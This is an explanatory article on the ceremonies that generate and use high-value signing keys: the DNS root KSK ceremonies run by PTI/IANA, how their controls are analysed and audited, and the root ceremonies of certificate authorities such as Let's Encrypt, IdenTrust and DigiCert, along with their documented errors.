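The backups are at greatest risk in transit between the two sites, so PTI moves them before the key enters service. When it generates a new KSK, trusted staff carry copies to the other site. If anyone loses track of a package, PTI must consider the key compromised and never use it. Once a KSK is in service, no copy may leave the two sites.

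PTI's newer HSMs, Thales Lunas, instead copy their keys only to modules in the same "domain", and membership depends on a secret called the domain key. The backups, again two for each site, are small HSMs rather than smartcards, and both the domain key and the officers' credentials protect their contents. Rebuilding the domain key still takes five of seven people, but under the practice statement, these can be either share holders or Crypto Officers.

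Using officers is convenient because some of them come to every ceremony anyway, but it weakens the separation between what is kept inside the site and what is kept outside. IANA's policy requires each site to contain everything needed for operations with the key. If that includes the officers' credentials for the domain key, as seems likely, then the backups and the means of restoring them, once kept in different buildings, are now in the same cage, in different safes with different locks.

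### Seven people and the internet

Journalists noticed the scheme early and usually reported that seven people held the keys to the internet. ICANN's *The Problem with "The Seven Keys"* (2017) calls such articles "completely incorrect", because no key makes the internet work or stop working. The keys only authenticate DNS data. Others at ICANN objected less to the coverage. When The Guardian ran a version of the story in 2014, Davies (2014), in *the seven people who hold the keys to worldwide internet security*, credited it with making "a deathly boring procedure interesting".

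The number seven recurs in the design, which probably helped the myth spread. Each site has seven officers, there are seven share holders, and getting past the barriers requires seven people. But there are 21 volunteers in all, and even acting together, they would need PTI's staff to open the doors and safes. The officers' keys open metal boxes, and each share holder's smartcard contains a fragment of a key that decrypts another key.

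ICANN's correction is a little too reassuring. PTI signs the root's key sets about three months ahead. If it lost the ability to sign and did nothing, the last signatures would expire, and resolvers that check signatures would begin to reject genuine DNS answers. To many users, the internet would seem to have stopped working. PTI has plans for replacing a lost KSK in time, and the seven people described in the newspaper stories could neither cause this failure by themselves nor repair it.

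### Less than one in a million

The practice statement claims that if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the probability of finding a group that could defeat the controls by conspiring is less than one in a million. It does not include the calculation, but this is easy to reconstruct.

At one site, the chance that exactly three of the seven Crypto Officers are dishonest is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or 0.36%, where 35 is the number of ways to choose three people from seven. The chance that at least three are dishonest is 0.38%. The conspirators also need at least one of the two controllers of each safe to be dishonest. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, for one safe and 0.95% for both. If there were just one administrator and one witness, the chance that both were dishonest would be 0.05², or 0.25%. Multiplying the results for the officers, the safes and the staff gives about 9 in 100 million,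 which is about one-eleventh of the claimed probability.

However, conspirators can use any dishonest administrator and any dishonest witness with access. IANA's procedure requires at least two of each per site, with four of each in total preferred and no maximum. The next table gives the probability, in millionths, that a sufficient group exists.

| Administrators, and the same number of witnesses | At one given site | At either site, if these staff serve both |
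|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 3.66 |

The claim holds with the minimum staff. With the preferred four administrators and four witnesses, whether it holds depends on which sites each person can enter. If two administrators and two witnesses can enter only the East site and the others only the West, the total for both sites is 0.68 in a million. If all eight can enter both, it is about 2.5 in a million. Spare staff make it less likely that illness will stop a ceremony, but each one also gives conspirators another person to try to recruit.

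The claim could refer more narrowly to the chance that the particular seven people who provide access to an HSM on a given day are all dishonest, which is 0.05⁷, or less than one in a billion. But the wording about finding a group fits the larger pool better. The larger pool also fits the threat better, since conspirators would choose when to act.

The recovery route hardly changes the total. The chance that at least five of the seven share holders are dishonest is only 6 in a million, and for the older HSMs they would also need three dishonest staff members to fetch the smartcards.

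The practice statement assumes the 5% rate without giving evidence for it. Since seven people have to be dishonest at once, a small change in the rate makes a large difference. At 10% the result is about a hundred times higher, or 9 in a million with only one administrator and one witness. But the calculation also assumes that dishonest people will find and trust one another. An officer who proposes the crime to an honest colleague is likely to be reported, so the true risk from separate, self-interested individuals may be well below these figures.

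The multiplication is more doubtful, because it assumes that one person's dishonesty makes another's no more likely. The administrators, witnesses and controllers all work for PTI or ICANN, so a senior manager could give them all the same instruction, and they might obey it believing it was legitimate. Only the officers could then prevent misuse, and the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is one in 266. If the chance of staff receiving and obeying such an instruction were one in 3,800, this scenario alone would have a probability of about one in a million, equal to the whole estimate.

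Coercion also breaks the assumption, because honest people can be coerced. The mix of nationalities offers some protection while the officers are at home, since three governments would have to cooperate to pressure three officers from one site. But during a ceremony, everyone is in the United States, within reach of the same courts and police. The practice statement, which is subject to Californian law, lets PTI disclose confidential information when it believes in good faith that legal process requires it, and private keys are the first item on the list of confidential information. The clause looks like standard legal wording rather than a plan for handing over the KSK, but it doesn't exempt the KSK.

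The calculation also leaves out forced entry. An officer takes home the key to a box, but the credentials inside it stay in ICANN's safe. If a key is missing, IANA's procedure is for staff to break the box open and replace the lock. The practice statement requires three officers to be present whenever a box is opened, although IANA's 2022 staffing table lists only one for this procedure. Either way, an administrator, a witness and two controllers willing to break the rule could drill three boxes, take the credentials and enter the published PIN without any officer's help.

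They would leave three ruined boxes and several torn bags whose serial numbers are on record. So the officers' locks mainly ensure that misuse by ICANN itself leaves traces. The next officers to open the safe would see the damage, but each site holds a ceremony only about every six months. IANA recommends keeping video recorded between ceremonies for at least six months, so footage of a break-in soon after one ceremony might be gone by the next.

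## A root signing ceremony, step by step

Ceremony 63 took place in Culpeper, Virginia, on 12 November 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* gives the objective as signing the ZSK for the first quarter of 2027, though in practice PTI signs the key sets that contain it. The signing took about a quarter of an hour. Most of the afternoon was spent taking the HSM out of its safe, giving those present reason to believe that nobody had tampered with it, and putting it back.

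### A quarter in nine slots

IANA's procedure divides each quarter into nine slots of ten days, and extends the last slot if the quarter has more than 90 days. PTI signs one version of the root's key set for each slot, and each signature is valid for 21 days. The first quarter of 2027 has 90 days, so the dates on the normal schedule are as follows.

| Slot | Verisign publishes the key set from | Signature valid until | ZSKs in the set |
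|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 January | 22 January | Current and previous |
| 2 | 11 January | 1 February | Current |
| 3 to 7 | 21 January, then every ten days | 11 February, then every ten days | Current |
| 8 | 12 March | 2 April | Current |
| 9 | 22 March | 12 April | Current and next |

Verisign changes the ZSK every quarter. Resolvers cache key sets, so the next ZSK appears in the ninth slot, before Verisign signs anything with it. The previous ZSK stays through the first slot of the new quarter because resolvers may still hold answers signed with it. A new KSK takes over in the second slot of a quarter, so KSK-2024 began signing on 11 October rather than 1 October.

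PTI must hold each ceremony in the quarter before the one it covers, at least 33 days before the new quarter begins. For ceremony 63 the deadline was 29 November, which left PTI 17 days to spare. The last slot of 2026 begins on 20 December, and its signature is valid until 10 January. If ceremony 63 had failed, PTI would therefore have had 59 days to hold another before that signature expired. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*, PTI keeps the day after each ceremony free for a second attempt, and in an emergency it can hold a ceremony at 48 hours' notice.

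Once Verisign has the nine signed key sets, it can run the root for three months without PTI, and the KSK can stay in its safe. But PTI can't take a signature back. If a thief stole the ZSK on 5 January and Verisign replaced it two days later, the thief could still show resolvers the old key set, which is public, until its signature expired on 22 January. A thief who also took the eight unpublished key sets from Verisign could do this until 12 April. So signatures for future slots need protection, although signatures are not normally secret. IANA's procedure requires reasonable protection against public exposure when PTI hands them over.

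### Verisign's request

Days or weeks before the ceremony, Verisign sends PTI a key signing request, a file that lists the public keys for each slot. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) describes a web service that requires Verisign's computer to identify itself, then receives the file over an encrypted connection and checks it immediately. Verisign also signs each key set in the request with every ZSK in that set, to prove it has the matching private keys.

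PTI's staff then compute the file's 64-character SHA-256 digest and confirm it with Verisign by a separate route, such as a telephone call. If an intruder on the web server had swapped in a false ZSK, the two digests would differ. The comparison matters because the HSM will sign whatever key set it receives. If the request contained a false ZSK, PTI could follow every step of the script correctly and still give an attacker a signature on the attacker's own key.

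### Signing in and opening the safes

Visitors to ceremony 63 could check in from 11:30 a.m. and have lunch in the building. At a routine ceremony, staff escort everyone in about 15 minutes before the start. Participants sign an attendance sheet at tier 3, then take their seats in the ceremony room. The live broadcast of ceremony 63 was due to begin at 1 p.m., or 18:00 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which the logs use.

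Anyone may watch the ceremony, but IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* says the room has space for only a few observers and advises other viewers to read the draft script before the broadcast. In *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023), Verisign says the script also becomes the record, because the Internal Witness initials each step on paper and writes down the time as the Ceremony Administrator finishes it.

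These times come from one clock that everyone in the room can see. If the witness used a wristwatch and the laptop ran four minutes fast, it would be hard to match entries in the laptop's log to the script or the film.

Staff and officers then open the two safes and the deposit boxes, and each safe's controller signs its log. They bring out the officers' credentials, the HSM, the laptop and the medium that holds its operating system, all in sealed bags. In the ceremony room, the administrator reads out the number of each bag and the HSM's serial number. The witness checks these numbers against the record from the last time PTI used the equipment.

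Anyone with scissors can open the plastic bags, but a cut is obvious and a replacement bag has a different number. An intact bag with a matching number therefore suggests that nobody has handled the HSM since the last witnesses watched the administrator seal it. That inference fails if somebody finds a way to open and reseal a bag without leaving a trace. IANA's procedure allows for this possibility by recommending that a share holder's bag be replaced if it has "visible wear or known vulnerabilities".

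### The signing computer

An HSM has no keyboard or screen for this work, so PTI connects it to a laptop that is never on a network. The laptop starts from a removable medium containing the Ceremony Operating Environment (COEN), a version of Debian Linux bundled with PTI's signing tools, some utilities and a software library from the HSM's manufacturer. COEN runs directly from the medium and starts afresh each time, so a stray file or virus from one ceremony should not survive until the next.

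PTI publishes the system image, an exact copy of what is on the medium. It published two for the November event, versions 2.0.1 and 3.0.0. Version 2.0.1 was new at ceremony 57 in 2025, according to a Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, from August 2026, lists only 2.0.1, so PTI probably introduced 3.0.0 in Culpeper.

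To show that the laptop is running a published image, the administrator displays the medium's digest and reads it aloud while others check it against the published one. People are bad at comparing digests, so in 2017 PTI made the task easier by adding the PGP word list to the script for checking the system disc and the flash drives. Andres Pavez, PTI's key manager, announced the change to participants in a message forwarded in *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 29 Changes* (James, 2017).

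The word list turns each byte, or pair of characters, into an English word, so the digest becomes 32 words that alternate between two and three syllables. The bytes E5 82, for example, become "topmost Istanbul". A listener can follow words more easily than characters, and if the reader skips a word or swaps two neighbours, the alternation breaks.

This check can be partly circular. If the laptop computes the digest using software from the medium under test, a doctored system could display the expected words. Computing the digest on a separate computer that PTI had never started from that medium would give better evidence. PTI changed from DVDs to SD cards in April 2023, as Filip noted in slides about serving as a Crypto Officer (*Root Zone KSK ceremony*, 2023). This makes the problem a little more important, because the contents of a card are generally easier to alter than those of a finished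 DVD.

### Four runs in fourteen minutes

The log file names from ceremony 63 include times, which give a rough chronology. PTI started recording the HSM's messages at 18:51, nearly an hour after the scheduled start. Three Crypto Officers have to present their credentials before the HSM will sign, and the signing program first ran at 19:25.

At the start of a run, the administrator loads Verisign's request from a flash drive. The program rejects the file if it is malformed or contains requests for signatures in the past or too far in the future. The program also needs PTI's response from the previous ceremony to link the new request to the last one. This works because the first key set of a quarter includes the previous ZSK, which PTI has already certified. Verisign has used that ZSK to sign the key set in the new request, which an impostor without it couldn't do.

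The participants can also check where the request came from. A Verisign representative they know reads the digest aloud, in the room or over a speakerphone, and they compare it with the one on the laptop's screen. IANA's procedure requires either this reading or the software's check of the link, but not both. Voice-cloning software has made a phone call weaker evidence of identity than it was in 2010, so the check of the link is probably stronger. If the link is missing, staff may override the software only after confirming the request with a known source by telephone or another separate route.

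The program then has the HSM sign the key sets for all nine slots and writes the results to a file, the signed key response. Normally one run is enough. But in November 2026, PTI was partway through changing the KSK and wanted ways to pause or reverse the change, so there were four:

| Start (UTC) | Purpose of the signatures |
|---|---|
| 19:25 | Go forward to the next phase of the change |
| 19:32 | Back out after going forward |
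| 19:35 | Extend the current phase |
| 19:39 | Back out to an earlier phase |

Afterwards the administrator copies the responses to a flash drive and deactivates the HSM. Deactivation is hard to forget because it has its own line in the script and several people are waiting for it before they can leave.

### Resealing and signing off

Under IANA's procedure, nobody may leave until the HSM, the other equipment and the officers' credentials are back in the safes, in new sealed bags that participants have signed. The witness records the numbers on the new bags, and participants at the next ceremony will check the bags against these numbers. The administrator or a colleague seals the files that must leave the building in another bag while the witness watches. A second copy of the files goes to storage at another location.

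At the end, the witnesses attest that PTI followed the ceremony's procedure. They include the Internal Witness, staff who hold no trusted role, and outsiders such as auditors. After the broadcast, those who attended in person discuss what PTI could do better next time. The schedule for ceremony 63 allowed half an hour for this.

A routine ceremony takes about three hours, but ceremonies often include work besides the signing. Filip gives two examples. At ceremony 45, in May 2022, PTI also reissued officers' cards, destroyed an HSM and replaced two volunteers. The ceremony took 14 people six hours, and its 54-page script apparently grew to 131 pages once PTI had added annotations and attachments. At ceremony 49, where PTI generated a new KSK, 19 people took three and a half hours to complete a 44-page script, which grew to 83 pages.

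### Departures from the script

A ceremony has so many steps that something usually departs from the script. PTI calls this an exception, and the cause may be a mistake in the script, a missed step, an absent participant or faulty equipment. The officer writing for LACNIC reported that ceremony 57 was the first without an exception since they took the role two years earlier.

When this happens, according to IANA's scheduling page, the participants discuss the problem, agree on a plan, carry it out and document the exception for the auditors. The administrator formally makes the decision but must consult the Internal Witness first. Every exception, however small, counts as an incident and goes through PTI's incident procedure. If a fault stops the ceremony and PTI can't restart it in time, the administrator must report this to PTI's security operations team, which reports it to the authority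 in charge of the KSK policies.

Exceptions are frequent, but most seem to be minor. Kolkman (2017), in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*, called the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful" and more or less apologised for writing the same account each time. A long series of ceremonies with no exceptions would be harder to believe. A witness who records minor exceptions, such as a command typed twice, is also more likely to record a serious one, such as a torn bag.

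### What PTI publishes and what it keeps back

PTI put about 18 gigabytes of material from the November event online, nearly all of it film.

| Material from ceremony 63 | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Proposed script | See what PTI planned before the ceremony |
| Annotated script | Compare the plan with the initials, times and exceptions |
| Film from three cameras, and the archived broadcast | Watch each step and compare it with the annotated script |
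| Two system images and their digests | Recompute the digests and examine the software |
| Signing computer's log | Read the commands and the results |
| HSM log | Compare the HSM's messages with the laptop's log |
| Four signing logs | See which keys and dates PTI signed in each run |
| Script and film of an HSM acceptance test | Watch staff check a new module before it enters service |

The acceptance test addresses the risk that, before any ceremony, someone intercepts a new HSM on its way from the factory and substitutes another. Staff compare the HSM's serial number, and the number of the bag it came in, with information that the manufacturer sends separately. This would expose a crude substitution, but not a change made inside the factory.

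PTI records the HSM's messages on another computer, so the log survives when someone switches the HSM off, unlike DigiNotar's. Publishing the ceremony materials takes a few days. Ceremony 59 was held on 13 November 2025, and Foley (2025) announced its materials six days later.

Some things have to stay private, such as the safe combinations and the codes for the doors and alarms. PTI also develops the signing software in an internal repository and publishes only the finished versions.

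In April 2020, PTI signed for three quarters in one ceremony because of the pandemic. It held back the signatures that Verisign did not yet need, and Pavez (2020) reported that Verisign received the last batch on 16 November, nearly seven months after PTI made it. If Verisign had received all three batches at once, anyone who stole them along with the ZSKs would have had much longer to misuse them. IANA's procedure now requires PTI to encrypt digital copies of signatures held for later quarters and to keep physical copies in sealed bags. This rule dates from 4 November 2020, when PTI had already been storing the signatures for more than six months.

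### The SOC 3 audit

The public has to rely on auditors for what it can't see. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* offers yearly SOC 3 reports from independent accountants. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of audits designed by AICPA, the American institute behind WebTrust. PTI's managers first state in writing that their controls met certain criteria over a given period. The auditors then look for evidence. They might choose a few entries to the safe room and compare the door records with the list of authorised staff and that day's script.

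A SOC 2 report describes the controls, how the auditors tested each one and what they found. Only selected readers receive it. The public version, a SOC 3 report, gives the auditors' opinion and a general description of the system but leaves out the individual tests and their results.

The restriction applies even to Crypto Officers. In the 2017 exchange that James forwarded, Anne-Marie Eklund-Löwinder asked Pavez for the documents on how PTI manages changes to its software. She was the head of information security at the foundation that runs Sweden's .se domain, and as a Crypto Officer she held a key to a deposit box whose contents the software used. Pavez replied that the documents were part of the SOC 2 audit and not public, although the accounting firm PwC had reviewed them.

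Pavez did point to a review PTI had published, in which an independent company called Snake Hill Labs examined the new signing code. PTI has also become more open since then. The software maintenance procedure, one of the documents Pavez described as private in 2017, is now public, and the October 2025 edition is on IANA's website.

A clean SOC 3 report means an audit firm with access to private records, and a reputation to lose, found them satisfactory. Outsiders can't repeat the audit. The auditors also examine only a sample of the year's activity, so they can miss a single improper entry to the safe room unless it left a trace somewhere they chose to look.

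### Packet Clearing House's version

Other operators have borrowed the form of the root ceremony. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that runs internet infrastructure, signs zones for other organisations using scripts with the same numbered steps and spaces for initials and UTC times. In its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018), the person who opens the safe records every item removed, with its bag or serial number, and puts it where all participants can see it. The administrator then reads out the HSM's numbers. Another step is to check that the audio recorder has backup power, so that a power cut can't stop the recording.

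In Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2017), the administrator starts the laptop from a disc and sends its display to a screen that everyone can see. The administrator then sets the laptop's time by the wall clock, repeating the command until the two match.

The larger difference is that PTI uses its HSM with one key for one zone and never has the private half of the ZSK, while Packet Clearing House, in January 2014, processed many zones in a batch from a data file with one line per zone. For each zone, a program created any new KSK or ZSK it needed, signed the key set, saved both keys in encrypted form, and then deleted them from the HSM.

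Packet Clearing House made both keys itself, so it had no second organisation to read out a digest. The witnesses also had a harder job. A person can follow the signing of nine key sets, but when a program works through a long list of zones, witnesses can do little except watch it run and trust that the data file was right. Between ceremonies the keys existed as encrypted files, so their safety depended on whoever could decrypt them. In that respect they were closer to an AI developer's wrapped data keys than the root's KSK is.

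### Watching from home

A viewer of ceremony 63 can check its main result without trusting anyone at PTI. In January, anyone can fetch the root's key set, check its signature with the trust anchor, and compare the ZSK and dates with those in the signing log. If they match, the KSK signed what PTI said it would sign. Anyone who watched the November broadcast can also compare it with the video PTI published later, and anyone who recorded the broadcast could prove that an edited version was false.

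The software is open to inspection, within limits. A viewer can compute the digest of the published image and compare it with the words spoken in the room. The source code for COEN and the signing tools is public, so a programmer can look for a back door or try to build an identical image from the source. But the library that communicates with the HSM comes from the manufacturer, and a camera can't show what is in the laptop's chips.

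The HSM itself is even harder to judge, because the film shows only a box that accepts credentials and returns signatures. A hidden second copy of the KSK, or a flaw in how the HSM generated the key's random numbers, would not be visible. Viewers have to rely on the manufacturer, the laboratories that test such devices, and the people who generated the key to rule out these problems.

Film of a ceremony cannshow that nobody used the KSK between ceremonies. If a group of insiders secretly signed a key set containing their own ZSK, nobody else would know until they used it. The evidence against such misuse comes from matching bag numbers, safe logs, and door and alarm records. A viewer can compare the bag numbers in the annotated scripts of successive ceremonies at the same site, but the routine door and alarm records go to the auditors.

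The Crypto Officers fill part of this gap because, unlike a viewer, they can turn a bag over to look for a cut, notice that a lock feels different, or ask the administrator to stop and explain. Since IANA expects them to report back to the wider community, a viewer who doubts PTI can ask them what they saw.

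## 2012 to 2026: auditors witness certificate authority ceremonies

Anyone can watch PTI use the KSK online. When a certificate authority creates a root key, usually only its own staff and an auditor are in the room, and the public gets a short report some weeks later. The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of certificate authorities and makers of browsers and similar software. It adopted its first Baseline Requirements on 22 November 2011, two months after the court declared DigiNotar bankrupt, and they took effect on 1 July 2012.

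The Forum has amended them more than a hundred times since. An amendment in August 2012 dealt with a fault that had helped the DigiNotar attacker. Under it, an authority's status server may no longer return "good" for a serial number the authority never issued, with a narrow exception.

### What a new root key requires

Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a certificate authority that generates a root key must write a script and follow it. A qualified auditor must watch the process, or the authority must film all of it. Either way, an auditor must then give an opinion on whether the authority followed its ceremony and whether its controls protected the key.

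The same rules apply to an intermediate key that belongs to an unrelated company, since that company will issue certificates whose trust depends on another company's root. The rules are much weaker for intermediate keys that the root's operator, or a company in the same group, makes for itself.

| Step | Root key, or an unrelated company's intermediate key | Operator's own intermediate key |
|---|---|---|
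| Written script | Required | Recommended |
| Auditor present, or full video | Required | Recommended |
| Auditor's report | Required | Not required |
| Secure room, several trusted staff, HSM and log | Required | Required |

The difference makes sense if the main concern is repair, since an operator can replace its own intermediate far more easily than a root. On the other hand, the false certificates at DigiNotar came from intermediate keys. (An auditor at their creation wouldn't have helped, because the intruder used the keys where they were.)

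The HSM must meet level 3 of FIPS 140, a US government standard with four levels, or a comparable international standard. Only staff in trusted roles may back up, store or recover the key, and at least two of them must act together in a secure place. If a copy leaves the HSM, the authority must protect it with encryption, physical security or both. Any encryption must be strong enough to resist attack for the rest of the key's life, so for a 20-year root the authority has to guess what attacks will be possible in the 2040s. The authority's disaster plan must also provide for an HSM, and the means to activate it, at another location.

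The Forum has left the section on M-of-N thresholds blank, so an authority can comply with two people, while PTI needs seven. The sections on activating and deactivating keys are blank too, although keys that stayed active were largely the problem at DigiNotar. Each authority sets its own rules for this in its practice statement, and the Forum has separate network security requirements.

The auditor has to see the key's creation, or a video of it, but need not see every later use. Those uses include signing a new intermediate certificate and signing the revocation list, which the root key must do at least once a year. A root key may not sign certificates for ordinary websites. The authority has to log the key's creation, backup, recovery and destruction, and keep those records for at least two years after the key's last certificate expires or the key is destroyed, whichever comes later.

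### What browser makers require

The Baseline Requirements are binding only once browser makers adopt and enforce them. In practice, an authority has to satisfy the root programmes of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which decide whose roots go on the lists and add their own conditions.

Mozilla's *Complete Audit History* calls for public audit statements covering the whole time since the key was created, starting with the ceremony report, so an authority can't generate a key privately, use it for some years and then present it as a new root. The Chrome Root Program also accepts only keys generated in the five years before the application. Mozilla proposed the same limit for version 3.1 of its policy, and under *MRSP 3.1* the key's generation date would come from the auditor-witnessed ceremony report.

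Google also limits how long Chrome will trust a root. It first proposed seven years, but the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* says it settled on 15 after hearing from authorities and studying how long new roots take to spread. An authority that wants to stay in business therefore has to hold a root ceremony every decade or so. These regular ceremonies also preserve experience, because an authority that created a root only once in 25 years would probably have nobody left who had done it before.

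Auditors will soon have to report in more detail. According to Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*, authorities that certify websites will need a Detailed Controls Report for annual audit periods starting on or after 1 July 2027. The report must describe the controls, how the auditor tested them and how well they worked. PTI's SOC 2 report contains similar detail.

### Let's Encrypt's ceremony of September 2025

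Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, created its newest roots in Utah on 3 September 2025. Its existing roots, X1 and X2, were ten and five years old. Gable (2025) had posted the plan to a Mozilla mailing list on 18 July, under the title *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony*. He included sample versions of all the certificates and asked readers to look for mistakes that the designers and their checking software had missed.

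The ceremony produced two roots. YR uses RSA, and YE uses ECDSA, a newer signature scheme with smaller keys. Let's Encrypt had created X1 and X2 five years apart, but wanted the new pair to be the same age so that it could replace both together. Each root then signed three intermediates. *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* (Gable, 2025) explains that Let's Encrypt's software picks an intermediate at random for each website certificate. This discourages customers from writing programs that accept only one of them, which would make that one hard to replace.

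No browser had the new roots on its list yet, so Let's Encrypt also cross-signed them, using the old root keys to sign certificates for the new ones. A browser that has only X1 on its list can then check X1's signature on YR, YR's signature on an intermediate, and the intermediate's signature on the website's certificate. The cross-signs last seven years instead of the previous five, because Gable expects the next ceremony in 2030 and didn't want them to be close to expiring then.

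The auditor was the accounting firm BDO. According to BDO's *Report of the Independent Accountant*, its staff studied the plan, compared the script with industry practice and watched every procedure in person. They also tested the controls over the private keys, the backup copies, and the physical keys, tokens and passwords that give access to them. On 30 September, Let's Encrypt's executive director signed a statement that the organisation had followed its script and its published practices. The same day, BDO concluded that this statement was fair "in all material respects".

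BDO's report covers the two roots but not the six intermediates, which the Baseline Requirements don't require it to cover. It doesn't reproduce the script, mention any departures from it or name the people who held the credentials, so readers can't see the evidence behind BDO's conclusion. Some reports give a little more detail. GoDaddy's *Root Key Generation Ceremony Report*, from August 2025, lists the procedures by name and date of last revision, including the one for copying keys to a backup HSM.

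Websites were using certificates under YE by July 2026. APNIC's *The delicate art of cryptographic maintenance* (2026) describes one site where a common program for managing certificates had left out the intermediate certificate that connected the site's certificate to the root.

### One file instead of many commands

In an ordinary ceremony, the operator types a long series of commands and a witness tries to check each one before it runs. Let's Encrypt's open-source program *ceremony* replaces those commands with a single configuration file. The operator types one command giving the file's location.

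The file first specifies one of six jobs: create a root, sign an intermediate, cross-sign another root, prepare a request for another authority to sign, generate only a key, or sign a revocation list. For a root, the rest of the file specifies the key's type and storage location in the HSM, and the certificate's name, dates and permitted uses. The program then generates the key inside the HSM and writes out the public key and the certificate.

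Reviewers can read the file weeks ahead, and its format allows comments so that each setting can have an explanation beside it. Staff can also run a nearly identical file on a test HSM. At the ceremony, the witness only has to confirm that the program is reading the approved file, for instance by comparing digests, instead of judging fifty commands as they are typed.

Reviewers still have to catch errors in the file. In the program's own documentation, the sample file for creating a root names it "CA intermediate", and the sample for an intermediate names it "CA root". The swap is harmless in an example, but nothing in the documentation suggests that the program would reject it in a real ceremony.

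### A wrong command and an ignored warning

Certificate authorities in Mozilla's programme must report their mistakes publicly, usually on its bug tracker, Bugzilla. In one report, IdenTrust described the kind of error that a configuration file should make less likely.

On 29 April 2024, IdenTrust tried to create an intermediate certificate. It had rehearsed this on a test system two weeks earlier without problems. But at 15:00 the operator gave the company's own program a wrong parameter, and the program created a root certificate instead, using the key of a root that browsers already trusted. A witness was present but didn't notice the mistake until the certificate existed. The operator soon saw it too, and five minutes later they started again with the right parameter.

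IdenTrust revoked the stray root certificate on 7 May and reported no harm to anyone outside the company. It also had to revoke the intermediate certificate from the second attempt, because that certificate contained a notice that the Baseline Requirements don't allow. Participants on Bugzilla disagreed about whether the stray certificate broke any rule, since an authority may have good reasons to issue a second certificate for the same root key. One thought it posed no concrete risk but objected to a root key signing something that nobody could revoke.

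They agreed more about the remedy. IdenTrust first proposed reminder training for witnesses. Mathew Hodson replied that the staff had surely been trained already, and he wanted the real ceremony to run the commands from the rehearsal automatically. IdenTrust instead split its program into one for roots and one for intermediates, so that the operator chooses between them before the ceremony starts. It also evaluated Let's Encrypt's program and decided that switching would not be a significant improvement. The split prevents this particular error, but it would not have kept the forbidden notice out of the intermediate.

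A checking program can catch such errors if people pay attention to its results. Sullivan (2020), in *DigiCert*, reported ten faulty intermediate certificates from ceremonies between February and July 2020. Eight, made for Microsoft, had a policy setting that the rules allow only for an authority's own intermediates. Another had a type of signature that Mozilla no longer accepted, and the last lacked the address of the revocation list.

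DigiCert used a linter, a program that checks a certificate against the rules. The linter flagged the missing address on a test version of the certificate and again on the finished one, and the team carried on both times. A review after the ceremony found the fault, and DigiCert revoked that certificate three days after making it. A wider scan then found the other nine. DigiCert first said that the linter had not flagged Microsoft's certificates, but later said that it had and that staff had dismissed the errors as false alarms.

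The company stopped all ceremonies for publicly trusted certificates until its software could prevent staff from continuing after an error. In the new process, the software first builds a dummy certificate with the full contents of the real one, checks it, and produces a ceremony script only if it finds no error. The ceremony tool can then sign only those contents, and afterwards another program compares the result with the original request. While this work was under way, which lasted until December 2020, the discussion on Bugzilla revealed two more faulty intermediates. No linter had flagged them because nobody had written a check for their particular fault.

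Since 15 March 2025, the Baseline Requirements have obliged every authority to run a linter on a certificate before issuing it.

### The field that was not in the file

Let's Encrypt had a good program, checking software, an auditor and a public preview, but its 2025 ceremony still produced faulty cross-signed certificates. They lacked the extended key usage field, which limits what a certificate can be used for. Browser makers share a database of certificate authorities, and its policy has required the field in cross-signed certificates since 15 June 2025, less than three months before the ceremony.

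The error surfaced eight months after the ceremony. Cyber Security News' *Let's Encrypt Halts Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Certificate Incident* (2026) reports that engineers learned of a possible problem at 18:37 UTC on 8 May 2026 and immediately stopped issuing certificates. They resumed at 21:03. According to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026), the organisation then revoked and reissued its cross-signs. It didn't have to revoke any website's certificate, but it advised some customers to renew theirs because older browsers might not accept them without the new cross-signs.

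The timing was lucky because Let's Encrypt had planned to move its default type of certificate, which most customers use, to the new roots on 13 May.

The program's documentation from December 2025 suggests how the mistake happened. The program always adds the field when it signs an ordinary intermediate, but leaves it out when it cross-signs a root, and the configuration file has no option for adding it. A reviewer could therefore have approved every line of the file without noticing the omission. The sample certificates probably lacked the field too, in which case the mistake was publicly visible for nearly seven weeks before the ceremony. Szőke Sándor of the Hungarian company Microsec wrote to Gable about a missing field, but it was a different, optional one.

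BDO's opinion can still be correct, because it covered how Let's Encrypt created and protected the keys. An auditor who watches people follow a script exactly may not notice that the script predates a new rule.

Earlier, in October 2020, IdenTrust found in a final review that two intermediate certificates it had signed lacked the same field. They appear to have been Let's Encrypt's R3 and R4, which IdenTrust had cross-signed so that older devices would accept them. A user of Let's Encrypt's forum had also noticed the omission and asked about it in *Why don't the cross-signed R3 and R4 certificates contain a ExtendedKeyUsage Extension*.

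None of these errors exposed a private key. They were all in certificates, which outsiders can download and check. An employee who secretly copied a key during one of these ceremonies would leave no faulty certificate to find, so the incident reports are poor evidence about how well witnesses prevent theft.

### Two similar devices in Cologne

An operator can also send the right command to the wrong HSM. The CCAT Observatory team at the University of Cologne noticed this risk when it held its first root ceremony on 29 April 2026. The Baseline Requirements didn't apply, because the certificates were only for the observatory's own systems, but the team still had a script, an operator and a witness.

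Its two HSMs were USB sticks of the same model, one for the root key and one for the intermediate. CCAT's *Lessons learned* says the original plan was to leave both plugged in and tell them apart by their electronic labels. But a stick has no label until somebody initialises it, and before then a command goes to whichever stick the laptop detected first. The operator could have set up the wrong stick as the root, and the root key could then have gone to the server room meant for the intermediate instead of to a safe.

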